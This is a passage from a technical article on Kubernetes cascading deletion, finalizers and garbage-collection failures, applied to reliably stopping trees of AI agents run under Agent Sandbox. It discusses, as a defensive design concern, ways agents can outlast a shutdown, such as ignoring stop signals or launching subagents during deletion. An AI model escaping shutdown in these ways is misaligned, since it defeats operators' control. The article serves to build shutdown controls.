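2. A worker finds the Deployment's dependents in the graph and removes their references to it. Here the only one is the ReplicaSet's.
3. The worker removes the `orphan` finalizer from the Deployment, and the API server removes the Deployment's record.

The ReplicaSet and the three Pods remain, and the containers run without interruption. Partway through the deletion, the Deployment may still exist with a deletion timestamp, while the ReplicaSet no longer has an owner reference to it.

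The finalizer enforces the order of steps 2 and 3 by keeping the Deployment's record until the references are gone. If the record disappeared first, the ReplicaSet would briefly name an owner that did not exist, and the collector could delete the ReplicaSet. The Kubernetes design also makes an exception in the test for live owners, counting a Deployment with the `orphan` finalizer as live even after its deletion has begun, so that the collector does not delete the ReplicaSet while a worker is trying to orphan it.

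In the design document, a request for foreground deletion also overrides an earlier request for orphaning, because the API server removes any `orphan` finalizer when it adds the foreground deletion finalizer. This prevents an object from having instructions both to delete its dependents and to keep them.

Side by side, the three deletions of myapp look like this:

| | Background | Foreground | Orphaning |
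|---|---|---|---|
| `propagationPolicy` | `Background` | `Foreground` | `Orphan` |
| What the API server does first | Removes the Deployment's record | Sets the Deployment's `deletionTimestamp` and adds `foregroundDeletion` | Sets the Deployment's `deletionTimestamp` and adds `orphan` |
| Reply to the user | "Success", with the Deployment's name and UID | The Deployment's record, with the timestamp and finalizer | The Deployment's record, with the timestamp and finalizer |
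| What the collector does next | Finds the ReplicaSet's owner absent and deletes the ReplicaSet | Starts foreground deletion of the ReplicaSet, which gets its own timestamp and finalizer | Removes the ReplicaSet's reference to the Deployment |
| How the collector finishes | Finds the Pods' owner absent and deletes the Pods | Deletes the Pods, then removes the ReplicaSet's finalizer, then the Deployment's | Removes the Deployment's finalizer |
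| Effect of `blockOwnerDeletion: true` | None | The ReplicaSet waits for the Pods, and the Deployment waits for the ReplicaSet | None |
| Order in which records disappear | Deployment, ReplicaSet, Pods | Pods, ReplicaSet, Deployment | Deployment only |
| What an observer finds midway | No Deployment, possibly no ReplicaSet, and Pods that are still stopping | A Deployment and a ReplicaSet with deletion timestamps, and Pods that are still stopping | A Deployment with a deletion timestamp, and a ReplicaSet that may already have no owner |
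| What remains | Nothing | Nothing | The ReplicaSet and three running Pods |

The three Pods can disappear in any order. Background and foreground deletion stop the containers at about the same time. If each Pod takes 20 seconds to stop and every other step is almost instant, the last container stops after roughly 20 seconds under either policy. The Deployment's record disappears at the start under background deletion and at the end under foreground deletion. Choosing foreground deletion for agents would therefore give a team better information about a shutdown but wouldn't speed it up.

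### A dependent with two owners

Suppose two Deployments, myapp and reports, read their settings from the same ConfigMap object. A user has added both Deployments to the ConfigMap's owner references, with `blockOwnerDeletion: true` on each. The user then deletes myapp.

If the user chose background deletion, myapp's record disappears and the collector checks the ConfigMap. The collector keeps the ConfigMap because another owner, reports, still exists.

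Foreground deletion brings two rules into conflict. The ConfigMap has to stay because reports is still live, but its blocking reference to myapp would keep myapp's record in the database for as long as the ConfigMap existed. The collector resolves this by removing the ConfigMap's reference to myapp, which lets myapp be deleted and leaves reports as the only owner. This explains why the definition of `blockOwnerDeletion` has the owner wait until the reference is gone, which can happen while the dependent still exists.

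If the user later deletes the reports Deployment with either cascading policy, the ConfigMap has no live owner left and the collector deletes it. The collector would also delete it if both Deployments were in foreground deletion at once, because neither would count as live.

Removing the reference could matter for agents. If C belonged both to O and to another orchestrator, P, foreground deletion of O's record would leave C running with only P as its recorded owner. An investigator could not later tell from the ownership graph that C had ever worked for O. An emergency stop for everything O was using would need a list of O's dependents from before the deletion, or a separate launch history.

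### Orphaning the top of a three-level tree

Orphaning deletion affects only one level. When a user orphans the dependents of myapp, the ReplicaSet loses its reference to the Deployment, but the Pods keep their references to the ReplicaSet:

| Object | Owner before the deletion | Owner after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | none | (the Deployment no longer exists) |
| ReplicaSet | Deployment | none |
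| Each of the three Pods | ReplicaSet | ReplicaSet |

The ReplicaSet still works normally, and deleting it with a cascading policy also deletes its Pods. The user loses only the Deployment's handling of software updates. A new Deployment can adopt the ReplicaSet if their templates match. The Pods are left without an owner only if the user also deletes the ReplicaSet with the orphan policy. They then keep running, but nothing replaces them if they fail.

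In the database job, orphaning deletion of O would leave A, B and C without an owner, while D and E would still belong to A. An operator could later stop A and reclaim D and E with it. Orphaning makes sense if O has crashed and the team wants its subagents to finish. But the graph would then contain three separate trees, rooted at A, B and C. The ownership links would not show that these had been parts of one job, so an operator who changed their mind would have to find and stop all three. Orphaning deletion leaves labels unchanged, so a label with the job's name would make the three trees easier to find.

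### The default policy and its history

Most delete requests probably do not specify a policy, so the default matters. Kubernetes currently defaults to background deletion, both for kubectl commands without the `--cascade` flag and for API requests without a `propagationPolicy`. A finalizer already on the object can change this default. For example, if an object has the `orphan` finalizer, deleting it without specifying a policy keeps its dependents.

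Kubernetes originally kept dependents by default. In version 1.4 (2016), the delete request had a true-or-false option called `orphanDependents`. If a program left it blank, Kubernetes kept the dependents and removed their owner references, as if the option were true. When the developers added foreground deletion, one true-or-false option could no longer express all the choices. They considered adding a second, but each option could be true, false or blank, and the nine combinations would have been confusing. They instead replaced `orphanDependents` with `propagationPolicy`, a single setting that names the policy.

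The defaults were inconsistent for several versions. By version 1.6, kubectl deleted dependents by default, but a program that sent its own request to delete a ReplicaSet without specifying a policy could leave the Pods running. Before version 1.7, according to the Kubernetes project, a cascading deletion of a Deployment without the `Foreground` policy removed its ReplicaSets but orphaned their Pods. A likely explanation is that the garbage collector deleted each ReplicaSet without specifying a policy, and the default for ReplicaSets was still to orphan.

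Many controller resources orphaned their dependents by default until version 1.9, when the default changed to deletion. The Kubernetes documentation records the change but gives no reason. Orphaning may have been the original default for compatibility with older programs, which relied on a delete request removing only one object and did any further clean-up themselves. The change removed the mismatch with kubectl, which may have been part of the motive.

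Either default can do damage when a user forgets to specify a policy. Orphaning by default leaves unwanted work running, though somebody who notices can still stop it. Deleting by default ends the unwanted work along with anything worth keeping, and nobody can reverse the deletion. For agents, this would mean either five subagents still running with their credentials or a database copy that B never finishes. Deletion seems the safer default for a command that an operator uses to stop a misbehaving orchestrator. It is less clearly right when an orchestrator finishes its work and exits, because its subagents may still have useful work to do. A platform could use a different default for each event, or require whoever ends an orchestrator to choose a policy.

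## What cascading deletion misses, stalls on or deletes by mistake

The deletions of myapp went smoothly because every owner reference was correct, the collector could read every object and no other component held up the work. If any of these conditions fails, cascading deletion can leave a dependent behind, stop partway or delete an object whose owner still exists. A crash also does not trigger cascading deletion, and a program may still be running after its record is gone.

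### Dependents left behind

In the simplest case, the garbage collector keeps a dependent because it has no owner reference. Running the collector again will not delete the dependent, whether a program never wrote the reference or a backup tool removed it.

The collector can recover from a dependent that appears during its owner's deletion. Suppose an agent platform kept its records as Kubernetes does, an operator started foreground deletion of A, and A managed to launch one more agent, F, before it stopped:

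1. The collector receives the report that A's deletion has begun. Its graph lists D and E as A's dependents.
2. A launches F, whose record names A as its owner.
3. The records of D and E disappear. The collector has not yet received the report of F, so it finds no remaining dependents and removes A's finalizer. A's record disappears.
4. The report of F arrives. The collector looks up A, does not find it and deletes F.

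Between steps 3 and 4, an operator waiting for A's record to disappear would wrongly believe that the whole branch had stopped. The design document for foreground deletion allows this gap, but Kubernetes guarantees that the collector will delete F eventually, because the check starts from the dependent. Background deletion catches dependents that arrive late in the same way.

With orphaning deletion, the same delay could do harm. A worker removes the owner reference from every dependent it finds in the graph, but F would not be in the graph yet, so it would keep its reference. After A's record disappeared, the collector would find F's owner absent and could delete F, which the operator had asked to keep. The design document mentions a similar case for orphaning but does not describe the consequence.

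The collector can also miss every dependent of a particular type. It skips a default set of types by design, and it cannot track a type it cannot list or watch. Dependents of a type it cannot list or watch stay in the cluster after their owner is deleted, at least until the collector can read that type again.

### Outages caused by one unreadable type

In some documented outages, one unreadable type stopped garbage collection for the whole cluster. Users can add their own types by creating a CustomResourceDefinition (CRD), a record that describes the new type. If the type's format changes, the API server may still hold objects in the old format and call a separate program, a *conversion webhook*, to translate them on request. If the webhook is unavailable, requests to list the type fail. According to the documentation for Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters, the collector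 has to list everything to build its graph, so a broken connection to a webhook eventually stops all garbage collection.

This happened in an October 2021 case in the bug tracker of Red Hat, which sells OpenShift, a commercial version of Kubernetes. The webhook for a type called DevWorkspace pointed to a service that the cluster could not find. Stefan Schimanski, the engineer who diagnosed the fault, advised removing the CRD, which would also remove the webhook's definition. This fix is drastic because deleting a CRD also deletes every object of its type.

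A routine uninstall can put a cluster in this state, according to Red Hat's *Uninstalling an operator that uses conversion webhooks breaks garbage collection*. When a user uninstalls an operator (a packaged controller) through OpenShift's web interface, OpenShift removes the controller because it has an owner, but leaves the CRDs in place. The API server then still tries to call a webhook whose program is gone, so one cascading deletion can disable the garbage collector that all later ones need.

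Such a failure is easy to overlook because delete requests still appear to succeed. In Red Hat's *Cascading deletion does not work according to the ownerReference dependents*, a support article for OpenShift 4.6, a user deletes a Deployment but its ReplicaSet remains. Red Hat's *Timed out waiting for dependency graph builder during GC sync* includes a log from January 2023 in which the collector's attempt number 24,845 to load its graph timed out after 30 seconds. If all the earlier attempts took as long, the collector had been failing for more than eight days.

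The current Kubernetes documentation describes a milder effect, in which objects of a type the collector cannot read may be missing from its cache. This suggests that newer versions can keep processing the other types.

### Resources outside the cluster

Suppose B, the agent that copies the data, rents a disk from a cloud provider. The disk is not a Kubernetes object, so the collector cannot delete it, and the provider will keep charging for it after B has gone. To include the disk in the cascade, a team needs a record that stands for the disk, a finalizer on that record and a controller that can delete the real disk. The clean-up would then work like this:

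1. The controller creates the record with an owner reference to B and a finalizer, say `example.com/release-disk`. Only then does it ask the provider for a disk.
2. When B's record disappears, the collector sends a delete request for the disk's record. The API server sets a deletion timestamp but keeps the record, because it has a finalizer.
3. The controller sees the timestamp, asks the provider to delete the disk and waits for confirmation.
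4. The controller removes the finalizer, and the API server removes the record.

In step 1, the controller must add the finalizer before it rents the disk. According to Kubernetes' *Finalizers*, nobody can add a finalizer to an object after its deletion has begun. If the controller rented the disk first, a deletion before it added the finalizer would remove the only record of the disk.

Kubernetes also uses finalizers to protect objects that are still in use. A PersistentVolume, the record for a piece of storage, has the finalizer `kubernetes.io/pv-protection` while a Pod is using it. If a user deletes the volume then, its status changes to Terminating, and the deletion finishes only when the Pod stops using it.

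### Deletions that stall

A finalizer usually contains no instructions, so the clean-up depends on the controller that responds to it. If somebody uninstalls that controller or it keeps crashing, the finalizer stays and the record remains in deletion indefinitely. Nobody can cancel a deletion, so it can finish only if the clean-up gets done or somebody removes the finalizer by hand.

Under foreground deletion, a stalled record with `blockOwnerDeletion: true` holds up its owner and its owner's owner. In the database job, one leftover disk record could keep the records of B and O waiting to be deleted long after all six agents had stopped. A stalled record can also delay the deletion of its whole namespace. The developers of foreground deletion expected some namespace deletions to time out for this reason.

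A forced deletion does not bypass a finalizer. Many Kubernetes components used to be written as if a delete request with a grace period of zero would remove a record immediately. When the developers designed foreground deletion, the API server did not return an error if a finalizer kept the record in place, so a program could treat an object as deleted while it still existed. On a Pod, a finalizer preserves only the record. The kubelet still stops the containers, so the record of a Pod stuck in deletion may describe a program that ended long ago.

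Removing the finalizer by hand lets the record be deleted without the clean-up. If the record is a PersistentVolume, the storage may stay at the cloud provider and keep costing money, according to *Stop Messing with Kubernetes Finalizers* on martinheinz.dev. Argo GitOps Promoter, a tool that manages software releases through pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository), keeps a record in the cluster for each pull request. According to its documentation, if somebody removes the finalizer from that record, the pull request may stay open on GitHub with nothing left in the cluster to close it. Agents also leave this kind of unfinished work.

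Kubernetes therefore advises against removing a finalizer by hand unless the user understands its purpose and has completed its cleanup another way. For the disk, that would mean checking the provider's own list and deleting the disk there first.

### Live objects deleted by mistake

Kubernetes forbids an owner reference to an object in another namespace, but the API server accepts one. In *Garbage collector behavior on invalid ownerReferences for existing uids across namespaces*, Yu and other Kubernetes developers (2019) discuss whether the server should reject such references. One of them, Daniel Smith, argues that checking is difficult because a cluster can combine several API servers, and the server that handles the request may have no information about an owner stored by another. The mistake therefore goes undetected until the garbage collector examines the object.

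Unless the dependent has another live owner, the collector then deletes it, even though the owner it names may be running normally elsewhere. Since version 1.20, Kubernetes also reports a warning event with the reason `OwnerRefInvalidNamespace`. This command lists such events:

```
kubectl get events -A --field-selector=reason=OwnerRefInvalidNamespace
```

Scholz reports in *Roles are immediately GCed when TO or UO are configured to watch* that software for running the messaging system Kafka had this fault. The software created Roles, which are records of permissions, in one namespace and named an owner in another. On Kubernetes 1.20, the garbage collector deleted the Roles immediately, and the components that needed them did not work. Scholz's remedy is to leave out the owner reference. The Roles then survive, but another program has to delete them when the Kafka installation is removed.

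A cluster-scoped object that names an owner in a namespace has the opposite problem. The collector cannot resolve the reference and never deletes the object. Red Hat's *Backport "Use spec.Namespace to prevent collisions rather than ownerRef"* reproduces the warning for one such object, a cluster-wide claim on a domain name. For an object with a single owner reference, the possible outcomes are:

| What the reference names | What the collector does |
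|---|---|
| An existing owner in a permitted place | Keeps the object |
| An owner of a known type that does not exist | Deletes the object |
| An owner of a type that the cluster does not have | Keeps the object |
| From an object in a namespace, an owner in a different namespace | Deletes the object and reports a warning |
| From a cluster-scoped object, an owner in a namespace | Never deletes the object and reports a warning |

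Before version 1.20, one invalid reference could also lead to the deletion of other objects whose references were correct. The fault lay in the collector's memory of absent owners, which held only each owner's UID and not the namespace in which the collector had looked. Suppose an owner with UID 1111 lives in the namespace team-a with a valid dependent, and somebody copies the dependent to team-b without changing its owner reference:

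1. The collector examines the copy, looks for the owner in team-b and does not find it.
2. It deletes the copy and remembers that UID 1111 is absent.
3. It examines the original in team-a, finds UID 1111 in its memory and deletes the original too.

The original could survive if the collector examined it first, so the same mistake did not always have the same result. In the discussion with Yu, Michael Morello reports that a user had copied objects between namespaces in this way. When the Controller Manager restarted, the collector deleted some of the original namespace's PersistentVolumeClaims, which are requests for storage. Jordan Liggitt, who wrote the fix, expected a solution in which the collector would track the owner's namespace, API group and kind along with its UID. In November 2019 he judged the necessary changes too risky so late in a release, and the fix arrived a year later in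 version 1.20.

*DaemonSet with existing owner garbage collected* (Robson, 2020) documents what was probably the same bug on a customer's OpenShift cluster. The DaemonSet, an object that runs a Pod on each machine, was part of Trident, a program that connects applications to their storage. At 19:20 the collector logged that the DaemonSet had an existing owner and would not be deleted. Four minutes later it deleted the DaemonSet, although nobody had changed the owner. Applications lost access to their storage, but no data was lost. Less than a second before the deletion, the log shows the collector processing the owner with a blank namespace. A cluster-scoped object that named the same owner might explain the blank namespace. The engineer assigned to the bug linked it to Liggitt's fix, and Red Hat closed the bug after adopting Kubernetes 1.20.

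An older bug, which Red Hat fixed in 2018, could occur even when owner references were valid. After the cluster's controllers restarted, the collector sometimes deleted a running application whose owners still existed. An engineer reproduced the bug more simply by creating a ConfigMap in a namespace, naming one of the cluster's machines as its owner, and restarting the controllers. Kubernetes permits this reference because machines are cluster-scoped. The collector apparently treated the owner as missing before it had loaded enough information to find it. To check the fix, testers created one ConfigMap owned by an existing machine, one owned by a machine that did not exist, and one with an owner of an unknown type. After a restart, the collector deleted only the ConfigMap whose machine did not exist.

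The API server can also return a misleading 404 ("not found") response while it is starting, which the garbage collector takes as evidence that an owner does not exist. The bug report *kube-apiserver must not return 404 to garbage collection controller before being ready* (Kashem, 2021), which was marked urgent, gives the necessary rule in its title. An agent platform would need the same caution, because a database restart could end healthy subagents if the clean-up program treated every failed lookup as proof that an orchestrator had gone.

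### Crashes and processes that outlast their records

A cascade starts when a record is deleted. If O ran in a Pod that owned the Pods of A, B and C, and O's program crashed, O's record would still exist and the collector would delete nothing. By default, the kubelet restarts the crashed container inside the same Pod. If the container keeps crashing, the kubelet waits 10 seconds before restarting it, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes. The Pod keeps its UID, so the subagents' owner references remain correct. But if O lost its memory of which subagents it had launched, it might start a second set beside the first.

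If the Pod's settings rule out restarts, the Pod enters the phase `Failed` and its record stays until a person or a controller removes it. A separate Kubernetes controller, PodGC, cleans up finished Pods, but normally only after their number exceeds a threshold. While O's record exists, the owner references of A, B and C remain valid, so cascading deletion does not remove these agents even though O's crash has orphaned them. Besides recording ownership, the system needs some component to detect the crash and request the deletion.

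Stopping a deleted Pod also takes time. When a user deletes a Pod, the kubelet first runs any clean-up command the Pod specifies, then has a TERM signal sent to the main process in each container, asking it to stop. Any process still running after the grace period, 30 seconds by default, receives a KILL signal, which it cannot ignore. The kubelet has the Pod's record removed only after the processes have stopped. If the kubelet restarts while waiting for them to stop, the grace period starts over. An agent that ignores the TERM signal can keep using its tools until the KILL signal arrives.

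These waits can add up where Pods own other Pods. In the myapp example, only the lowest records had containers, so background and foreground deletion took equally long. Under background deletion of O's Pod, the collector would start deleting A, B and C only after O's record had disappeared, and D and E only after A's had. If every agent took its full 30 seconds to stop, D and E would stop after about 90 seconds. Foreground deletion would send the deletion requests down the tree without waiting for each level to stop, so all six agents could stop after about 30 seconds.

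If a machine loses contact with the control plane, the control plane marks the machine's Pods for deletion after a timeout, but their records can remain in the Terminating state indefinitely, according to ahmet.im. Their containers may still be running. If O were on that machine, background deletion would not remove its subagents on healthy machines either, because O's record would still exist.

A user can remove the stuck record with a forced deletion, but in an example from Red Hat, the command prints a warning that the resource may continue to run. The collector cannot distinguish a record that the kubelet removed from one that a user forced out, so a foreground deletion of O could finish while an agent was still working on the disconnected machine. After the forced deletion, a user could also start a new Pod with the old one's name while the old one was still running.

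PodGC also removes some Pod records without the kubelet's confirmation. It deletes Pods assigned to a machine that no longer has a record in the cluster, and Pods already being deleted on a failed machine that an administrator has marked as out of service. Both rules are safe if the machine is off, but if it has only lost its connection to the control plane, an agent on it may still be able to reach the internet, call its language model and use its credentials.

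## AI agents run as Kubernetes objects

Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for running AI agents. In November 2025 it became a formal subproject of SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group concerned with running applications. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) presents it as a safer way for agents to run code that nobody has checked. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can reach.

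Agents fit the older Kubernetes object types poorly. A Deployment runs interchangeable copies of a program, whereas an agent is usually a single copy that keeps its own files and sits idle between bursts of work. A team could give each agent a one-Pod StatefulSet, a Service and some storage, but the Kubernetes blog calls this "an operational nightmare" at scale. Agent Sandbox groups each agent's Pod, Service and storage under one Kubernetes object.

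The installation instructions in Kubernetes' *Overview* use version 1.0.2 of the project, whose record types are at API version v1beta1. According to Kubernetes' *Self-Hosted Sandboxes*, Google's managed edition still serves the older v1alpha1, in which some fields have different names.

### Four types of record and their owners

A *Sandbox* describes one Pod with a stable hostname and, optionally, storage that survives restarts. A *SandboxTemplate* holds settings that many Sandboxes can share. A *SandboxWarmPool* keeps a chosen number of Sandboxes running before anyone needs them, and a *SandboxClaim* requests one Sandbox from a pool. Kubernetes' *Runtime API*, the project's reference for these types, describes the following ownership:

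| Object | Owner |
|---|---|
| SandboxTemplate, SandboxWarmPool or SandboxClaim | none |
| Sandbox that a user creates directly | none |
| Sandbox waiting in a pool | the SandboxWarmPool |
| Sandbox that a claim has taken | the SandboxClaim |
| Pod, storage volumes and Service (if any) | the Sandbox |

A pool's record contains the name of its template, and a claim's record contains the name of its pool, but neither name is an owner reference. Deleting a pool should therefore remove the Sandboxes still waiting in it but not those already claimed.

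The last row of the table often covers only a Pod and its volumes. According to Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.4.6!*, the controller has created a Service only on request since version 0.4.6, because thousands of Services slow down a cluster's networking.

The Sandbox controller can also adopt a Pod, volume or Service that has no owner, for instance after somebody deletes and recreates a Sandbox. Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.5.0rc1!* reports that the controller now adopts such a resource only if it has the label `agents.x-k8s.io/adoptable: "true"`. The release notes describe the earlier behaviour as a critical vulnerability that could allow someone to hijack resources. Unwanted adoption by ReplicaSets was mostly a result of user error, but on a cluster that runs untrusted code it could be an attack.

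### Deadlines and shutdown policies

A Sandbox runs until somebody deletes it, unless its `shutdownTime` field contains a date and time. At that time the controller deletes the Pod and any Service. A second field, `shutdownPolicy`, determines what happens to the Sandbox's own record. SandboxClaims have fields with the same names, but the effects differ:

| `shutdownPolicy` | Expiry of a Sandbox | Expiry of a SandboxClaim |
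|---|---|---|
| `Retain` (default) | The Sandbox's record and volumes stay | The claim's record stays, but its Sandbox goes |
| `Delete` | The Sandbox's record and volumes go | The claim goes, and its Sandbox with it |
| `DeleteForeground` | Not available | The claim stays, marked for deletion, until its Sandbox and Pod have terminated |

`Retain` could surprise a team because it preserves the agent's files when set on a Sandbox, but only the claim's record when set on a claim. When a claim with `Retain` expires, the controller still deletes the Sandbox, and the garbage collector then deletes the volumes that the Sandbox owns. If B had saved half of the copied data to one of those volumes by the time its claim expired, that data would be lost.

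`DeleteForeground` applies only when a claim expires. An operator who deletes a claim by hand and wants to follow the shutdown has to specify foreground deletion in the delete request.

Claims also have a `ttlSecondsAfterFinished` field, which sets how long a claim remains after its agent finishes. If C completes the documentation at 15:00 and the field is 600, the claim expires at 15:10. Whether the timer starts depends on the Pod's restart policy, as Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox Shutdown Time* explains. Under `Always`, the Kubernetes default, C's container restarts every time it exits, so C never counts as finished and the timer never starts. Under `OnFailure`, the timer starts after a clean exit but not after a crash, and under `Never` it starts after either. A `shutdownTime` works under all three policies. For coding agents, the project recommends `OnFailure` with a `shutdownTime`.

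The project's Python library can set the deadline in the request that creates the claim. The Go library has no such option yet, so the guide's example creates the sandbox first and adds the deadline in a later request. A crash between the two requests would leave a sandbox with no deadline. The Go example also schedules a call to `DeleteAll` for when the program ends, but like recursive shutdown, this clean-up depends on the launching program ending in an orderly way. Go skips the call if somebody kills the program or if the program exits through `log.Fatal`, which the example uses for most of its errors.

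### How a sandbox changes owner

Starting a new Pod takes about a second, which is a noticeable delay when a user is waiting for an agent. A warm pool avoids it by changing the owner of a Sandbox that is already running:

1. The pool creates Sandboxes from its template and owns them while they wait.
2. A user or program creates a SandboxClaim that names the pool.
3. The controller chooses a waiting Sandbox and transfers its ownership from the pool to the claim. On the Pod, it replaces the pool's label with one containing the claim's UID.
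4. The pool starts a new Sandbox to fill the gap.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, the controller changes both labels in a single update, so the Pod never has both at once. After the transfer, the pool no longer manages the Sandbox, so an administrator can change the template without the pool replacing an agent in the middle of its work.

A claim that includes its own environment variables or storage cannot use a waiting Sandbox. The controller has to start a new Pod for it, because these settings are fixed when a Pod is created.

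Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.4.3!* reports a fix for a bug in the transfer. Kuo (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Agent Sandbox updates*, told Kubernetes developers about this version on 1 May 2026. The controller reads from a local copy of the cluster's stored state, and this copy can be slightly out of date. The release notes describe the fault only as "duplicate Sandbox adoption", but the fix suggests a sequence like this:

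1. The controller gives Sandbox 1 to a claim.
2. It processes the claim again before its local copy shows the change.
3. It finds no Sandbox that belongs to the claim, and gives it Sandbox 2 as well.

Version 0.4.3 records the name of the chosen Sandbox on the claim, so the controller can check whether the claim already has one. The developers first stored the name in a label and later moved it to an annotation, because a label value can have at most 63 characters.

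If the claim owned both Sandboxes, deleting the claim would have removed both, so the extra one would have wasted resources only while the claim existed. But owner references alone did not prevent the duplicate, because the controller had to search for the claim's dependents and the search used old data. An agent platform could make the same mistake if it retried a launch request and started two copies of D. It could avoid this by giving each request an identifier and launching only one agent per identifier.

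### No record of launches between agents

If one agent launches another's sandbox, Agent Sandbox does not record it. None of its four types has a field for a parent agent, and the owner references it writes cover an agent's resources but end at the claim.

If each of the six agents had its own claim, the cluster would contain six separate trees:

```
Claim O → Sandbox O → Pod O and volumes
Claim A → Sandbox A → Pod A and volumes
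Claim B → Sandbox B → Pod B and volumes
Claim C → Sandbox C → Pod C and volumes
Claim D → Sandbox D → Pod D and volumes
Claim E → Sandbox E → Pod E and volumes
```

Deleting O's claim would remove O's sandbox and files, and the other five agents would keep running.

The controller also could not infer the missing links from who created each claim. By default, the Pod of a Sandbox made from a template gets no Kubernetes credentials, so A could not create the claims for D and E. It would have to send a request to another program, a *launch service*, which would appear as the creator of every claim in the job. The launch service could record the links, however, because it receives the request and can identify the agent that sent it.

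### An ownership design for the six agents

A SandboxClaim has ordinary Kubernetes metadata, so the launch service could add an owner reference in the same request that creates the claim. The reference should go on the claim, not the Sandbox, because the Sandbox already has the claim as an owner. If it had a second owner, it would survive the deletion of either owner alone.

The obvious owner is the Pod of the agent that asked for the launch. O's Pod would own the claims of A, B and C, and A's Pod would own those of D and E. The alternative is a durable *task object*, a record of a piece of delegated work that exists whether or not any Pod is running. Agent Sandbox has no such type, so the team would have to define one. With one task per agent, the graph would look like this:

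```
Task O
├── Claim O
├── Task A
│   ├── Claim A
│   ├── Task D
│   │   └── Claim D
│   └── Task E
│       └── Claim E
├── Task B
│   └── Claim B
└── Task C
    └── Claim C
```

Each claim still owns a Sandbox, as before. The claim for A might be:

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxClaim
metadata:
  name: agent-a
  ownerReferences:
  - apiVersion: example.com/v1
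    kind: AgentTask
    name: task-a
    uid: "7001"
    blockOwnerDeletion: true
spec:
  warmPoolRef:
    name: coding-agents
  lifecycle:
    shutdownTime: "2026-10-07T18:00:00Z"
    shutdownPolicy: DeleteForeground
```

The launch service should create the task before the claim. If it crashes between the two steps, it leaves a task with no agent, which is harmless. If it created the claim first, a crash could leave a running agent without an owner.

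With task objects, an operator can stop everything by deleting Task O, or stop only A, D and E by deleting Task A. Under foreground deletion, Task O's record disappears last, after all six Pods have stopped. Background deletion is quick because a task has no process to wait for, so the garbage collector can delete all the tasks almost at once. If every agent takes 30 seconds to stop, the whole job stops in about 30 seconds. Background deletion would take about 90 seconds if Pods owned other Pods, as in the earlier example.

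If Pods are the owners, the operator must also delete O's claim rather than O's Pod. Deleting the Pod would stop the five subagents, but the Sandbox controller would start a new Pod for O, which might launch all five again.

If O's container crashes and restarts inside the same Pod, neither design deletes anything. If the whole Pod fails, the outcome depends on the Sandbox setting `failedPodPolicy`. Its default, `Retain`, leaves the failed Pod's record in place, so A, B and C still have an owner and keep running without an orchestrator. The other value, `Recreate`, is meant to help O recover. It makes the controller delete the failed Pod and start a new one with a different UID. If the old Pod owned the subagents' claims, the collector would delete all five subagents, and the work O had delegated to them would be lost.

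Suspension causes the same problem. Agent Sandbox can suspend an idle agent by removing its Pod and keeping its volumes. An orchestrator is idle while it waits for its subagents, so it is a natural candidate for suspension. But if its Pod owned the subagents' claims, suspending the orchestrator would end the work it was waiting for.

| Event | Pods as owners | Task objects as owners |
|---|---|---|
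| O's container restarts in the same Pod | Subagents continue | Subagents continue |
| O's Pod fails, with `Retain` | Subagents continue without O | Subagents continue without O |
| O's Pod fails, with `Recreate` | Subagents stop, and O restarts | Subagents continue, and O restarts |
| Somebody suspends O | Subagents stop | Subagents continue |

With task objects, the restarted O can query the launch service for the tasks that belong to Task O and resume supervising them. If O does not restart, some program still has to determine whether to delete Task O. Agent Sandbox sets a `Finished` condition on a claim when its Pod succeeds or fails. A controller could watch for that condition and delete Task O if no replacement appears within, say, ten minutes.

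**A sixth subagent, launched during deletion.** Suppose the operator starts foreground deletion of Task O, and A asks for another subagent, F, while it is shutting down:

1. The collector requests deletion of Task A, which gets a deletion timestamp.
2. A asks the launch service to start F.
3. The launch service reads Task A, finds the timestamp and refuses.

The launch service could still read Task A just before the timestamp appears and then create F's task and claim. With a warm pool, F might start working in less than a second. The collector would delete F's task and claim once it found Task A gone, as it does with other objects created too late, but F could act before then.

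If Pods were the owners, the collector would remove F in the same way, but the launch service could not rely on the check in step 3, because a deletion timestamp on A's Pod might mean either that somebody had cancelled the job or that the controller was only suspending A.

Task objects are the better design for long jobs, but a task does not end when its agent does. If A finishes and nobody deletes Task A, D and E keep running. The deadline on each claim limits how long this can last. A team that always wants subagents to end with their orchestrator could instead make O's claim the owner of its subagents' claims. This needs no new type, and O's claim survives when O is suspended or its Pod is replaced. However, under `Delete`, `ttlSecondsAfterFinished` would end the subagents a fixed time after O finished, even if they were still working.

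### When the agent loop runs elsewhere

In all of these traces, the agent stops when its Pod stops, but this is not true of every agent that uses Agent Sandbox. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a service called Managed Agents. The service runs the *agent loop*, the program that repeatedly calls the model, on Anthropic's servers and stores the conversation and a queue of work there. A customer can run the agent's tool calls, such as shell commands and file edits, in its own cluster.

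In the Kubernetes guide's setup, a program called the dispatcher checks Anthropic's queue. For each item of work, it creates a SandboxClaim, labels it with the session's ID, and sends that ID to the Pod it receives from the warm pool. Each Pod serves one session, and a worker program in the Pod runs the tool calls and returns the results to Anthropic.

If an operator deletes the claim, the cascade removes the Sandbox and its Pod, and the commands running there stop. The loop, the conversation and the queue are outside the cluster, where the garbage collector cannot reach them. If the queue later contains another item for the same session, the dispatcher will create a new sandbox. Stopping the dispatcher would prevent this but also cut off every other session that uses the queue.

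An operator who watches only the cluster could also mistake a paused agent for a finished one. When a session goes idle, the worker exits and the controller routinely deletes the sandbox, even though the session may resume later.

The Pod also holds a key that lets the worker connect to Anthropic's queue. The key belongs to the whole environment rather than one session, so it remains valid after the Pod is gone. The guide recommends blocking almost all network traffic from the Pod except to Anthropic, which makes it harder for untrusted code to send the key elsewhere.

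The team could bring a hosted loop into the cascade by treating it like the rented disk in the earlier example. The agent's task object would store the session ID and have a finalizer, which a controller would remove only after Anthropic confirmed that the session had ended. Foreground deletion of Task O would then finish only after every loop had ended. This requires Anthropic to offer a request that ends a session and confirms that it has stopped.

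## How other agent platforms record parents and stop their descendants

Some agent platforms have their own way, without Kubernetes, of recording which agent launched which. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant whose agents run in a server process called the Gateway. Cloudflare Agents is a toolkit for building agents that run on Cloudflare's network. L3M, a research system from Amazon, keeps its agents' state in Git, a version control tool. Each can stop an agent and its descendants, but they differ in what triggers this and what remains afterwards.

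### Where each platform keeps the link

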